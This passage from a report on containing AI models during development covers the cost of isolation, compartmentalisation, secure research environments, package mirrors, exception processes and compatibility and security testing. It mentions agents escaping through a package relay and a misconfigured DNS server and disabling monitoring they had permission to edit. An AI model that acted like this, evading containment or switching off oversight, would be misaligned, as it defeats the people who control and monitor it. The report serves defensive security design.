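Neither side in The Next Web's account gives scores from the same test with and without live internet access, although that comparison would settle much of the argument. A laboratory could run the comparison with an older model that is too weak to do much damage. Suppose that model solves 50% of the tasks online and 40% offline. If its offline score rises to 48% when testers add local copies of the tools it downloaded, most of the gap came from missing files, and live access would add little. The result would only be a guide, because a stronger model might use the internet in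 ways the older one couldn't.

For many tests, the main burden of isolation may be collecting tools and documents in advance. Isolation will do more harm to tests that depend on live services or current information.

### Compartments and collaboration

OpenAI's measures mostly restrict models and the machines that run them, but stricter protection also restricts people. RAND, an American research organisation, studied such protection in a 2024 report on the theft of model weights. The report set out five security levels, each designed to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems.

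| Level for insights | Typical measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic security and common industry practice | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal classification of data, programmes against insider threats, divided networks | Substantial, but possible in a recognisable company |
| 4–5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the organisation operates |

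From level 2 upwards, the scheme relies increasingly on compartmentalisation, dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know everything. This limits what a thief can learn by getting into one compartment, but it also limits what staff know about the laboratory's work.

If 12 researchers can all discuss their work freely, there are 66 pairs who can talk to each other. Dividing them into three compartments of four leaves only 18 pairs, a fall of 73%. Many of the lost pairs would have had little to discuss. But if the program-repair researcher's training run keeps failing and the one person who has seen the problem before works in another compartment, she may spend a week rediscovering the solution. Neither of them will know this happened, so the laboratory can't easily measure the loss.

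Weights are easier to protect without such losses, because a laboratory can keep them on a few secured servers. Insights may be in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect the highest levels of security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights. They note that a laboratory could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

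Containing a model is more like protecting weights than protecting insights, because containment and weight security both put barriers around specific machines. This suggests that a laboratory could strictly isolate its training clusters and still let researchers talk to one another. The comparison is inexact because RAND's scheme deals with people trying to get information out of a laboratory, whereas a contained model may itself be trying to get out. If a model can read researchers' messages, for example, restricting what they write down may become part of containing it.

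RAND's conclusions about which measures would hinder work are informed judgements, drawn from discussions with experts, a literature review and an analysis of gaps in existing security. RAND didn't measure how much compartmentalisation slows a laboratory.

### Which costs have figures?

| Cost | Examples from 2026 | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| One-off migration | Adapting workloads; building the stored web | No total; only "great cost and delays" |
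| Continuing overhead | Monitoring; red-teaming; safety documentation; updating the stored web | Roughly 20% of monitored inference compute; hundreds of billions of tokens for one red-teaming exercise |
| Lost or delayed research | Paused training; Astra's later release; experiments nobody ran | Pauses of two weeks and 11 days, with different scopes |

The figures come from OpenAI, which had reasons to emphasise its sacrifices after an embarrassing incident. The dates of the pauses don't measure how much research was lost. Some work continued during both pauses, and researchers could write papers or fix bugs while they waited. However, the largest training run was on hold for longer than two weeks.

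According to RAND's report, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the two pauses had stopped all such progress at OpenAI for 25 days while its rivals continued at that rate, OpenAI would have needed roughly 7% more computing to match them. If progress is now three times as fast, the figure is about 24%. Both estimates are probably too high for the pauses themselves, because research didn't stop completely, but they leave out the workloads that waited longer.

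Nobody has published the corresponding figure for safety research. A two-week delay to an experiment on deception may do no harm unless it pushes the results past the arrival of the next model, in which case it may do serious harm.

### Can a laboratory afford this in a race?

Babcock and colleagues thought heavy containment was not feasible for a team in a race. By their definitions, monitoring at 20% is medium containment, and the stored copy of the web probably is too. The pauses counted as heavy containment while they lasted, because they completely stopped some of OpenAI's most important work.

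Competition evidently doesn't make stricter containment impossible, since a leading company accepted medium measures indefinitely and heavy ones for a few weeks, and delayed a major model in the process. Anthropic's decision in October means OpenAI wasn't alone in restricting live access, and each company loses less when its rival does something similar.

OpenAI would have had to strengthen its containment for Astra even without the July incident, although perhaps not so quickly. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development, not just at release, for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached that threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them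 without step-by-step human guidance.

But the same policy allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said it would not do so lightly. Around the start of December 2026, it called for rules requiring every laboratory to show that its safeguards work before going past agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI would benefit from rules that slowed its rivals, but Babcock and colleagues made the same argument.

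The permanent heavy measures in the 2017 paper remain untested, and RAND thinks some measures at its highest levels may need government help. The measures already in place will face a harder test if a rival's models become noticeably better at using the web because they train on the live internet. OpenAI will then have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to reconnect, while competition gives it a strong reason to decide that they are.

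## How can a container make the permitted way of working easy enough?

Strict containment has fewer drawbacks when researchers can follow the rules without much extra work. A laboratory can supply software libraries in advance, answer requests quickly and keep its strictest barriers for its riskiest work. These measures give researchers less reason to bypass the container, for example by plugging in a phone, but some also give a contained model something new to attack.

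### Secure environments for sensitive data

Statistical offices, health services and universities faced this problem before AI laboratories did. They let researchers analyse medical records and other sensitive data in *secure research environments*, also called trusted research environments or data safe havens. Researchers usually work through a remote desktop, so the data never reach their own computers, and somebody checks the results before releasing them.

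In *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019) describe a secure research environment designed at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They planned for accidents and attacks, but also for "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers get around security to make their work easier, for instance by copying a dataset to a personal device. They considered themselves morally responsible for breaches caused by researchers choosing not to use the secure environment, even when policy required them to use it.

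The design sorts work into five tiers and adds restrictions as the data become more sensitive.

| Tier | Data | Source of packages | Internet access from inside | Who approves other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Public, or suitable for publication | Public repositories | Yes | Nobody |
| 2 | Confidential but low-risk, or with identities reliably disguised | Full mirror, up to six weeks behind | No | The project's lead investigator |
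| 3 | Personal or commercially sensitive | Mirror of approved packages | No | Investigator and an independent referee |
| 4 | Could endanger people, or attract states and organised crime | Mirror of approved packages | No | Investigator and an independent referee |

Arenas and colleagues argued that putting work in too high a tier increases the risk to the data, because needless restrictions encourage workarounds. They gave no figures for this effect, but their argument fits the interviews on shadow security.

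The investigator and a representative of the organisation that supplied the data separately choose a tier. From Tier 2 upwards, an independent referee does too. The supplier is little affected by lost productivity and the researchers bear little of the risk, so neither is well placed to decide alone. An AI laboratory has the same split between its security team and its researchers, and could appoint a referee from another research group.

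The institute later published software for building these environments, called Data Safe Haven. Data Safe Haven's *Software approval policy* describes how packages get approved for the stricter tiers. Broadly useful packages come pre-installed, and a second list covers packages that only some projects need. Anyone who wants another package opens a request on GitHub and answers three questions:

- Is this the most widely supported package for the purpose?
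- What would it let you do that you can't do now, and what are the alternatives?
- What risks might the package or its dependencies bring?

The reviewers aim to approve requests unless security concerns outweigh the benefit, and they must explain any refusal. After approval, the administrators of each running environment decide whether to adopt the new list. The list must also include every dependency. In an example from Data Safe Haven's *Managing allowlists*, three requested packages need eight entries. If an administrator forgets one of the five dependencies, the installation may fail even though the reviewers approved the package.

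### What users and evaluators found

The available evidence from users covers British secure environments in general, not the Turing's. In *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024*, Welpton (2025) reported that many researchers believed it took more than a year to get access to data. They found the access procedures the most unclear and bureaucratic, followed by those for bringing files in and taking results out. They were also increasingly frustrated by the shortage of computing power. But most found the environment easy to navigate, more than 80% valued the training, and respondents warmly praised the support staff. At a community workshop recorded in UK TRE's *TRE Satellite Event notes*, participants said that unfamiliar tools were a barrier, as was having to give up a computer they had set up to their own taste.

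In SATRE's *Alan Turing Institute Data Safe Haven*, the institute assessed its own environment against a shared specification and reported several gaps. It centrally tracked departures from procedure only when they led to an incident report, and it listed active monitoring of service quality as a future improvement. Without those records, it can't readily tell whether the tiers have reduced workarounds.

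The same design may not work as well for an AI laboratory's own researchers. According to RSE TRE Community's *Project discussion* (2022), a set of notes from people who run these environments, researchers put up with the limits because they have no other way to reach the data. The program-repair researcher can often run her model on an ordinary cluster instead, so her container has to be easier to use than a data environment unless the laboratory stops her from running the model elsewhere.

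The threat also differs. Data Safe Haven treats new software as a low risk, partly because it presumes that approved researchers are trustworthy. In a container for AI, the model using a researcher's packages may be untrustworthy even if the researcher is not. The tiers and the approval process transfer well, but each opening in the barrier needs to be reassessed for this threat.

### Base images

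A *base image* is a ready-made set of system software and libraries that every job starts from. The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee offers one for its secure environment. HIC's *What does "Standard Offering" mean?* describes a workspace with PyTorch, TensorFlow, R and a code editor that requires no extra time from infrastructure staff.

Arenas and colleagues preferred to pre-install little and let researchers fetch the rest from a mirror, since packages in a large shared collection tend to conflict. They made an exception for PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are hard to set up. An AI laboratory could likewise limit its base image to what causes the most trouble: libraries that match the GPU driver, a profiler, a version of NCCL that works in the sandbox, and the offline settings for Hugging Face's software.

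If 40 researchers would each lose two days a year to these problems, the laboratory would lose 80 days. An engineer who spends two days a month maintaining the image would use 24 days a year, for a net saving of 56. The image adds some risk, because a flaw in it affects every job at once. The King's College London guide *risk awareness* also warns that unused packages widen the attack surface. Rebuilding the image every month and removing unused packages would limit both problems. Researchers will still need older images to repeat earlier runs exactly.

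The timing of installation matters too. Arenas and colleagues had staff install extra software while a virtual machine was online but held no data, then move the machine into the secure environment and never take it out again. A laboratory could similarly build an image with internet access, then cut the connection before loading the model, so that the model is never on a machine with an open connection.

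Some projects need software that no standard image will include. At EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, long-term projects can build their own software containers outside the secure environment and import them, according to the RSE TRE Community notes. This saves the administrators a lot of work, and users are generally happy to accept the risk of importing complex software. In AI containment, the risk isn't theirs alone to accept, so someone outside the project should check what the imported software can do.

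### Separate environments for low-risk and high-risk work

The Turing design uses scripts to create a new isolated environment for each piece of work, so one project can use several tiers. A team might remove names from medical records in Tier 3, then do most of its analysis in Tier 2, where more packages are available.

The program-repair researcher could do something similar. She spends most of her time on ordinary programming, and she can find most bugs with a tiny model that has no chance of escaping. She could do that work in an environment with internet access and move to the strict container only to train the real model. She would then run into the strict limits less often, and the laboratory wouldn't have to relax any of them.

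Her code still has to cross between the two, so Arenas and colleagues proposed a software "airlock". The researcher gets temporary permission to write to a storage volume but not to read from it. Once she has uploaded her code, she loses that permission and a reviewer checks the upload. The volume then appears inside the environment as read-only. Results leaving the environment need to be reclassified, because they may be more sensitive than the data that went in.

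That last rule matters even more for models, which gain abilities as they train. A checkpoint may belong in a higher tier than the one where training began, so the researcher shouldn't copy it back to her open environment just because the original model was harmless. The main danger of separate environments is misjudging which tier a model needs.

Large training runs need these divisions on a supercomputer. O'Reilly (2026) points out in *FRIDGE* that secure data environments and supercomputers are generally separate systems. FRIDGE, a Turing project, cuts off a group of computers inside a supercomputer from the internet and the other machines, then connects them to an existing secure environment through an encrypted tunnel. Projects with different rules can then share one supercomputer. O'Reilly described work to prove the approach on three large health datasets, so evidence from everyday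 use is still to come.

### Four ways to supply packages

Packages are the most common reason to want a connection, and a laboratory can supply them in four main ways.

| Design | Freshness | Delay for a missing package | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No package access | As old as the base image | Until the next image | Lowest inside the container, but researchers have most reason to use workarounds |
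| Live relay | Almost current | None | A possible route to the internet; newly poisoned packages |
| Scanned mirror | Days or weeks behind | Approval, scanning and the next copy | Poisoned packages that pass the scan; flaws in the mirror's own software |
| Fixed offline snapshot | As old as the snapshot | Until the next snapshot | Known flaws in ageing packages; no live connection to attack |

A live relay is the most convenient option. According to SATRE, the Turing uses one for most projects and a local mirror for the most sensitive. That is reasonable for trusted people, but when OpenAI used a relay for its agents, it became their main way out. A relay therefore suits low-risk work, such as the researcher's programming with her tiny model.

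A scanned mirror can avoid this weakness if it uses two servers. In Data Safe Haven's *Safe Haven Management design*, packages come in from the official repository through a pair of mirrors, but nobody inside can use the mirrors to reach the internet. If an intruder took over the internal mirror, network controls outside it would still block every connection to other resources. OpenAI's agents would then have had to find a second flaw. The first full copy of Python's public repository can take about two weeks, though a mirror limited to approved packages takes far less time.

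Mirrors can also hold back new releases for a few days while other people find out whether they are safe. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* describes a 2026 attack on a common open-source dependency that affected two devices in OpenAI's corporate network. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. A hold helps only if somebody notices the problem before it ends, and it also delays security fixes. Arenas and colleagues therefore wanted critical fixes to bypass the hold. They also noted that researchers like to adopt new packages early, so a long hold would frustrate them.

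A fixed snapshot is a dated, read-only copy of the packages on a network with no outside connection, so a model can't use it to reach the web or leave messages. It also makes runs easier to repeat, because every package stays at the same version. The packages become outdated, but this is less of a problem in the model's own sandbox, where the model can already run any code, than in the training software, which has to read whatever the model produces. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for software that a model's output could compromise.

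A laboratory could combine the last two designs by running a scanned mirror outside the container and taking a snapshot from it each week. The program-repair researcher would wait a few days for a new library, and the model would have no live service to attack. This seems the best of the four designs for a model that can find unknown software flaws.

FRIDGE uses a related idea for whole software containers. According to the Alan Turing Institute, its isolated computers get container images from a repository in a separate network, which holds researchers' own images and copies of approved public ones. The system that starts the jobs fetches the images, so the jobs don't need to contact the repository. Because the repository fetches public images on demand, containment depends heavily on the strict rule about who can contact it.

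### Clear refusals and quick answers

In a closed container, pip's error message about a missing package is misleading. A better message would read: "This package isn't in the snapshot of 1 December. Version 2.3 of a similar package is available. Request this one here; most requests take four hours." This tells the researcher what was blocked and what she is allowed to do next.

The mail stub in *Admin Hardening Options* does part of this for agents. It prints the policy and exits with a code that means "no permission", so a program can tell the refusal from a temporary fault. Data Safe Haven's *Using the Secure Research Environment* gives people similar help in advance by explaining which packages each tier allows and where to look if they need another.

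Messages like these take little effort to add and expose little, provided they don't reveal internal addresses or the exact pattern a filter looks for. Nobody appears to have measured how much they reduce workarounds, and they can't replace a barrier.

The permitted alternative also has to be available quickly. In the earlier example of the three engineers, cutting the approval time from eight hours to one removed their reason to use a phone. Welpton recommends publishing how long each step takes, automating repetitive work and investing in specialist support.

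Automatic checks could clear most package requests. Suppose a team receives 40 a week and spends 30 minutes on each, or 20 hours in total. If the checks settle 28 of them, the remaining 12 take six hours, and one person can probably answer them the same day. Arenas and colleagues suggested judging packages by features that are easy to check, such as how many users and developers they have, whether their source code is available and how often they are updated. These checks would catch an obscure package with a name similar to a famous package's, but not a poisoned release of the famous package, so the mirror still needs its scan and hold.

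### An exception process

Some work won't fit even a good standard set-up. The Turing design includes an exceptional procedure for sending sensitive data back to the organisation that supplied them. Two named people must authorise the transfer and state which internet addresses may connect and for how long. The system records the decision, and a temporary storage volume opens for that transfer only.

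An AI laboratory could use the same elements whenever it relaxes a limit. Suppose the program-repair researcher's training job hangs, and she needs a debugger to find out why.

| Part of the exception | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Attach a debugger to the training software; the logs and a smaller test didn't reveal the cause |
| Scope | The SYS_PTRACE permission for one job, with the model's shell switched off |
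| Owner | Her team leader, who answers for its use; a security engineer approves it |
| Expiry | 72 hours, after which the permission ends automatically |
| Logging | Each use of the debugger, in a log that the job can't edit |
| Review | Within a week: close the exception, renew it or build a permanent solution |

A researcher's request for an exception should explain what she has already tried, because the security team may know another way to meet her need. If she wants a dataset from the internet, for example, the team could download it for her.

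As OpenAI's package mirror showed, whoever sets the scope of an opening has to consider both its purpose and what it makes technically possible. In this example, the model's shell stays off so that the model can't use the debugging permission.

Automatic expiry closes the opening even if the researcher forgets to, as she forgot to unplug her phone. But it can ruin a long run, because Docker sets permissions like this one when a software container starts, and removing it means restarting the job. The system should warn her a day ahead and save a checkpoint before the permission expires. Otherwise people will learn to request more time than they need, such as 90 days instead of three.

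Packages need expiry dates too. UK TRE, a community of people who run secure environments, has a shared format for lists of approved packages that records each package's version and when it was approved or revoked. If somebody finds a flaw in a package, the security team can see which environments approved it and when.

Urgent cases need a faster procedure, but the Turing has no formal process for emergency changes, according to its self-assessment. A laboratory could let one on-call engineer grant a 12-hour exception to minor limits and require a second person to approve exceptions to security-critical limits. The review would follow on the next working day.

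### Which limits can users adjust?

Researchers would need to make many fewer requests if they could change harmless settings themselves. A sensible test is whether a wrong setting would hurt only the person who chose it. If the program-repair researcher sets too many data-loading workers or too little private shared memory, her own job crashes, so she should be able to change those settings within a quota without asking. Changes to outbound access, other people's files, monitoring, logs and the tests that score the model should still require approval, because a mistake there can harm others or hide what the model did.

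The second group needs enforcement that she can't switch off, even if she is trustworthy, because a coding agent that works with her permissions can change whatever she can. OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring that they had permission to edit.

*Admin Hardening Options* shows how to combine "self-serve" and "admin-enforced" protection. An administrator sets a baseline for the sandbox. Users can add folders of data and extra blocked paths in their own settings, but they can't remove the administrator's blocks. The script contains the location of the baseline file, so an agent can't redirect the sandbox to a laxer one by changing an environment variable. Data Safe Haven's *Built-in technical controls* describes a similar division, in which researchers may install libraries in their own space but have no administrator rights, and only system managers can change the infrastructure.

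Some rules fall between these two kinds because people could break them but have promised not to. In the 2019 design, Tier 2 users agreed not to copy text out through the clipboard, although the software allowed it. Data Safe Haven's *Sensitivity tiers* shows that the software now blocks this. Arenas and colleagues had already decided that a promise wasn't enough for file-copying commands, which they thought were so convenient that people would use them anyway. A promise gives even less protection in a container for AI, because the model hasn't made one.

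Researchers who need full control of a computer can have it in a place where it does no harm. Arenas and colleagues let staff keep self-administered machines but barred those machines from Tiers 3 and 4. Staff on managed machines could run virtual machines in which they had full control. The program-repair researcher could likewise have administrator rights in a disposable virtual machine, as long as its network limits are enforced outside that machine.

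### Learning from workarounds

A security team that hears about workarounds can tell which limits to redesign. If 14 of 20 reports in a month concern the same missing library, adding it to the base image will do more good than warning researchers about the workarounds. If people keep renewing the same exception, it should probably become a standard option, with its own security review.

People will report their workarounds only if reporting them doesn't get them into trouble. A laboratory could promise not to discipline anyone who reports a workaround promptly, but still close the hole at once and check whether a model used it. The program-repair researcher would hand over her phone's connection records, and the security team would find her a permitted way to install the library.

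Such a promise could encourage people to break a limit first and confess later. To prevent this, the laboratory could exclude from the promise anyone who hides a workaround, or who uses it again after a permitted alternative exists. It should also publish what it changed in response to reports, so that people keep sending them.

### Is every convenience a new attack surface?

A security specialist could object that mirrors, image repositories and exceptions add software and permissions that a model can exploit. A container without them has fewer weaknesses, and the events of 2026 strongly support this objection.

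Quicker answers, clearer messages and published waiting times give a model almost nothing to attack. Other measures, such as a package mirror, give it more, so they should be compared with what researchers would do without them. Suppose 20 teams a year connect a phone because they can't install packages, and each connection has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach. Together the connections create a risk of about 0.2% a year. If a mirror reduces the number of teams to two, it removes 0.18 percentage points of that risk. The laboratory is safer with the mirror as long as the mirror's own chance of causing a breach is below 0.18% a year.

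A read-only snapshot might well pass this test, but a live relay that thousands of capable agents can probe all day almost certainly would not. Agents got through OpenAI's relay less than three weeks after their first known attempt. The model's ability therefore matters more than how many researchers want the convenience.

The comparison also changes if the laboratory can prevent the workaround in another way. If its machines reject phones and other unapproved devices, the mirror removes hardly any risk. The laboratory may still want the mirror for the research it makes possible, but can't claim that it improves security.

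### When the work should wait

Sometimes every convenient option exposes the data too much. Arenas and colleagues advised that if anyone suspects data belong in Tier 4, everyone involved should reconsider whether to go ahead. Data Safe Haven still doesn't support that tier, and the Turing hadn't taken on any such projects. O'Reilly warns that FRIDGE may not be secure enough for highly sensitive data, because the supercomputer's owner could technically look inside the isolated part. The next project, TRUSTEE, is meant to prevent this with confidential computing.

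A laboratory should postpone some AI experiments if it can't build a replica or an isolated machine. The clearest case is a test in which a model that can break into computers needs live access to other people's services. A snapshot can't supply those services, and an exception would put their owners at risk. Another case is a task that requires a model to run its own GPU code when the model can probably defeat the GPU driver.

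The laboratory should record a postponement as carefully as an exception. Someone should be responsible for it, state what would allow the work to start (such as a working replica of the outside service), and set a date to review the decision. Otherwise the researcher may quietly drop the question or find her own way to answer it.

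## How can developers test compatibility before deployment?

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues advised container builders to find out what software AI researchers use, test the container with it, and give others prototypes to evaluate. They particularly wanted tests of GPUs and distributed computing. In 2016, they had suggested that someone make existing sandboxes work with common machine-learning libraries and document the settings that keep them secure. A builder who follows this advice still has to decide which of several hundred combinations to test, how many researchers to involve, and when the container is ready.

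The advice could become a procedure with eight steps:

1. List the workloads that researchers really run.
2. Choose which combinations of software, hardware and security settings to test, and record the results in a compatibility matrix.
3. Run new security rules in audit mode, on harmless work, to see what they would block.
4. Grant each workload the narrowest permissions that let it run.
5. Enforce the rules, and check that permitted work succeeds and forbidden actions fail.
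6. Ask researchers to try the container on their own work.
7. Release it to a few teams before everyone else.
8. Test again after every change to a library, driver or security policy.

Most of these steps are standard in software engineering. Combining them for AI containment is a proposal, and no laboratory appears to have published results from the whole sequence.

### What do researchers really run?

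Interviews alone produce an incomplete inventory, because people forget tools they use only once a month. A laboratory's job records can show which libraries, drivers and flags each job used, and how many machines it ran on. The inventory should also include jobs run on ordinary clusters and personal workstations. Researchers whose work failed in the old container have probably stopped using it, so counting only contained jobs would miss the people with the most serious problems. Interviews are still useful for finding out why a job needed something, such as an internet connection.

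Developers should record each software stack, meaning a set of libraries that run together, rather than only listing individual libraries. *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks (2022)* found that projects use different combinations of deep-learning libraries, and warned that conflicts between them can cause bugs.

Compatibility also depends on the hardware, drivers and security settings beneath the libraries. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (2022) describes a developer who installed a version of TensorFlow that needed a GPU with "compute capability" 3.0 or higher. The developer's card had 2.1, so the software didn't recognise it. On some machines with Secure Boot, a security feature that checks software as the computer starts, the NVIDIA driver won't load until somebody signs its kernel modules.

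The inventory should rank workloads by how much depends on them as well as by how often they run, because job counts alone can mislead. The program-repair researcher may start 200 small jobs a month and one large one, but she would be tempted to switch off the firewall for the large one. Babcock and colleagues wanted builders to consult all the major communities within AI. In a laboratory today, those would include the people who train models, those who inspect their internal workings and those who test them for dangerous abilities.

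### Choosing what to test

Suppose the inventory produces four software stacks, three GPU drivers, three levels of outbound access, two types of GPU, two cluster sizes and two kinds of storage. That makes

4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 288 combinations.

Testing them all one after another, at 40 minutes each, would take eight days, and the laboratory would have to repeat the tests after the next driver update.

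*Pairwise testing* reduces the work. The tester chooses a small set of combinations in which every option of one factor appears at least once with every option of every other factor. Each test contains one stack and one driver, and there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair them, so no set can have fewer than 12 tests. In this example, 12 are enough:

| Test | Software stack | Driver | Outbound access | GPU | Machines | Storage |
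|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning | Old | None | H100 | 1 | Shared |
| 2 | Fine-tuning | Current | Package snapshot | H100 | 8 | Local |
| 3 | Fine-tuning | New | Proxy | B200 | 1 | Local |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning | Old | Package snapshot | B200 | 8 | Local |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning | Current | Proxy | H100 | 1 | Local |
| 6 | Reinforcement learning | New | None | H100 | 8 | Shared |
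| 7 | Model inspection | Old | Proxy | H100 | 8 | Shared |
| 8 | Model inspection | Current | None | B200 | 8 | Local |
| 9 | Model inspection | New | Package snapshot | B200 | 1 | Shared |
| 10 | Evaluation | Old | None | B200 | 1 | Local |
| 11 | Evaluation | Current | Package snapshot | B200 | 8 | Shared |
| 12 | Evaluation | New | Proxy | H100 | 1 | Shared |

These take eight hours. With a column for results, the table becomes the compatibility matrix.

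Pairwise testing is well established. In a similar example from NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, ten tests cover every pair among 72 computing platforms. According to *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016), the best documented industrial trial covered eight projects at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Testing cost about 20% less and coverage improved by 20% to 50%.

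NIST's free ACTS software generates such tables. As NIST explains, the number of tests rises quickly with the number of options per factor but slowly with the number of factors. A fifth software stack would raise the minimum here from 12 to 15, while another factor with two options might not raise it at all. Limiting the options for each factor therefore helps keep the number of tests down. For drivers, a laboratory could test one version from each of the three branches that NVIDIA maintains, which Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers* describes. One of these branches changes little and has three years of support.

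Some combinations will be impossible to run, such as tests 4 and 10 if the old driver doesn't support the B200. Deleting those tests would leave two stacks untested with that driver, and changing both to the H100 would leave the reinforcement-learning stack untested on the B200. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints (2026)* notes that people often patch a finished set of tests in this way. It is safer to enter the impossible combinations in ACTS as constraints and generate a new set.

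The table also helps with diagnosis. Suppose only test 7 fails. Ten of its 15 pairs also appear in tests that passed, so if a single pair caused the failure, it must be one of the other five, such as the old driver with the proxy, or the proxy with eight machines. A few more runs that change one factor at a time would probably find it. This assumes that the same set-up always gives the same result, so developers can blame the wrong pair if the failure is intermittent.

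### What do pairs miss?

A test of every pair can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once. NIST collected data on how many factors it took to trigger failures in several kinds of software:

| Software | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
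| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |

Pairs account for 62% to 97% of these failures. No failure in the data depended on more than six factors, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering every combination of four to six factors for very strong assurance. In the example above, four-way coverage would take at least 72 tests, and six-way coverage all 288.

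The figures may be too optimistic. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing (2020)* tried the method on industrial embedded software with deliberately added faults. Pairwise tests found 52% of the faults on average, and four-way tests found only 60%. Such faults may differ from natural ones, and the paper calls the result inconclusive. It suggests that timing matters, which is plausible for containers too. A table of versions would not have predicted the overlapping steps that broke the Thunderbird build. NIST's data also include no machine-learning software.

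Some faults in GPU software appear only when three conditions combine. Apptainer requires the host's card and driver to both support the CUDA version and device level the program was compiled for. Suppose the evaluation stack fails only with the new driver on a B200. Test 12 combines that stack and driver, but on an H100, so all 12 tests pass. The six factors produce 362 three-way combinations. Each test covers 20 of them, so 12 tests cover at most 240 and miss at least a third.

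A laboratory can add tests where a three-way fault is most likely. There are 24 combinations of stack, driver and GPU, and the 12 tests in the table cover half of them. Repeating each test on the other GPU would cover the rest. The laboratory should also test its most common complete set-ups. For example, none of the 12 tests combines the reinforcement-learning stack with the current driver, the package snapshot and eight H100 machines with shared storage, so a laboratory that runs most of its jobs this way should add that test.

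Pairwise testing deserves less trust for security. NIST also analysed 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker crash or block a system, and found that a single factor was enough to trigger 93% of them, but the sample included only vulnerabilities that people had found and reported. A capable model can deliberately search for a rare combination, so the frequency of accidental failures is a poor guide to which vulnerability it will find.

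### Audit mode

An enforced rule usually stops a program at the first action it blocks. The researcher then has to fix that problem and rerun the job to find the next one, as she did several times when she moved her fine-tuning job to two machines. In audit mode, the rule logs the action but allows it, so one run can reveal many conflicts. Seccomp can log a system call and allow it, and SELinux's "permissive" mode works similarly.

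The log will contain some false positives. According to gVisor's *Applications*, most language runtimes check which system calls are available for reading and writing data, then use one that works. A program may therefore try a forbidden call, be refused, and carry on normally with another. The only way to find out whether a refusal breaks the program is to enforce the rule and run the program again.

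The log will also miss anything the program didn't do during the run. If the job never crashed, the log won't show that the rule blocks crash reports or checkpoint recovery. A tester should stop the job halfway and restart it during the audit. Audit mode doesn't help when a sandbox lacks a feature, because the sandbox can't let the program use a feature it doesn't have.

The security team can then use the log to grant narrow permissions, such as CAP_PERFMON for a profiler. To find permissions that aren't needed, the team can remove them one at a time and rerun the test, leaving each one off if the test still passes.

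Audit mode is unsuitable for a model that needs containing, because the firewall logs connections without blocking them. If the program-repair model contacts a machine on the internet, it will have escaped, and developers can't count on reading the log in time, as OpenAI found in July.

Security teams often write the list of permitted actions from the audit log. If the log contains a harmful action by the model and nobody recognises it, the finished rules could permit that action permanently.

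The audit should therefore use software whose behaviour is already known. The researcher can run her training code with a tiny, randomly weighted model, and replace the model's shell with a script of ordinary commands she wrote herself. If the laboratory can learn what it needs only by running the real model, it must keep enforcing an outer barrier, such as a network with no outside connection, while it audits the rule.

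### Pairing permitted work with forbidden actions

A container with no working barriers would pass every compatibility test. Each test therefore needs a partner that attempts something the container should prevent.

The Alan Turing Institute already works this way with its secure research environments. In its *Security evaluation checklist*, a tester in a Tier 3 environment installs pytz, an approved Python package, and then tries to install awscli, which isn't approved. The first installation must succeed and the second must fail. The tester also tries to reach an outside website with a browser and with curl, a download tool, and tries to look up the site's address with nslookup. All three attempts must fail. The lookup matters because one of OpenAI's models got out through a misconfigured DNS server in September.

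Installing pytz before trying awscli makes a refusal easier to interpret. If awscli fails to install, the cause could be the list of approved packages or a broken mirror, but the successful pytz install shows that the mirror works. For the same reason, a tester who tries to reach the internet from the container should use a server that the laboratory owns, confirm from outside that it responds before the attempt, and check afterward that it received nothing from the container.

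A similar set of tests for AI containment could look like this:

| Test | What must work | What must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Install an approved library | Install an unapproved one; store a file on the mirror; fetch an outside page through it |
| One training step | Load data, compute the error and update the weights | Read another project's data; change the tests that score the model |
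| Checkpoint and resume | Save, stop and continue from the same point | Replace a checkpoint from the model's shell; load a pickle file containing a harmless command |
| Several GPUs | Exchange data between the job's own GPUs | Use a GPU that belongs to another job |
| Several machines | Exchange data at the expected speed | Contact a machine outside the job, including over RDMA |
| Compilation | Compile GPU code with Triton and run it | Change the compiled files from the model's shell |
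| Profiling | Record where a training step spends its time | Attach to a process outside the job; mount the host's disk |
| Offline use | Run the whole script without internet access | Reach the laboratory's test server by web address, number or DNS lookup |
| Speed | Train for an hour at close to normal speed | Repeat two of the forbidden actions while the machine is busy |

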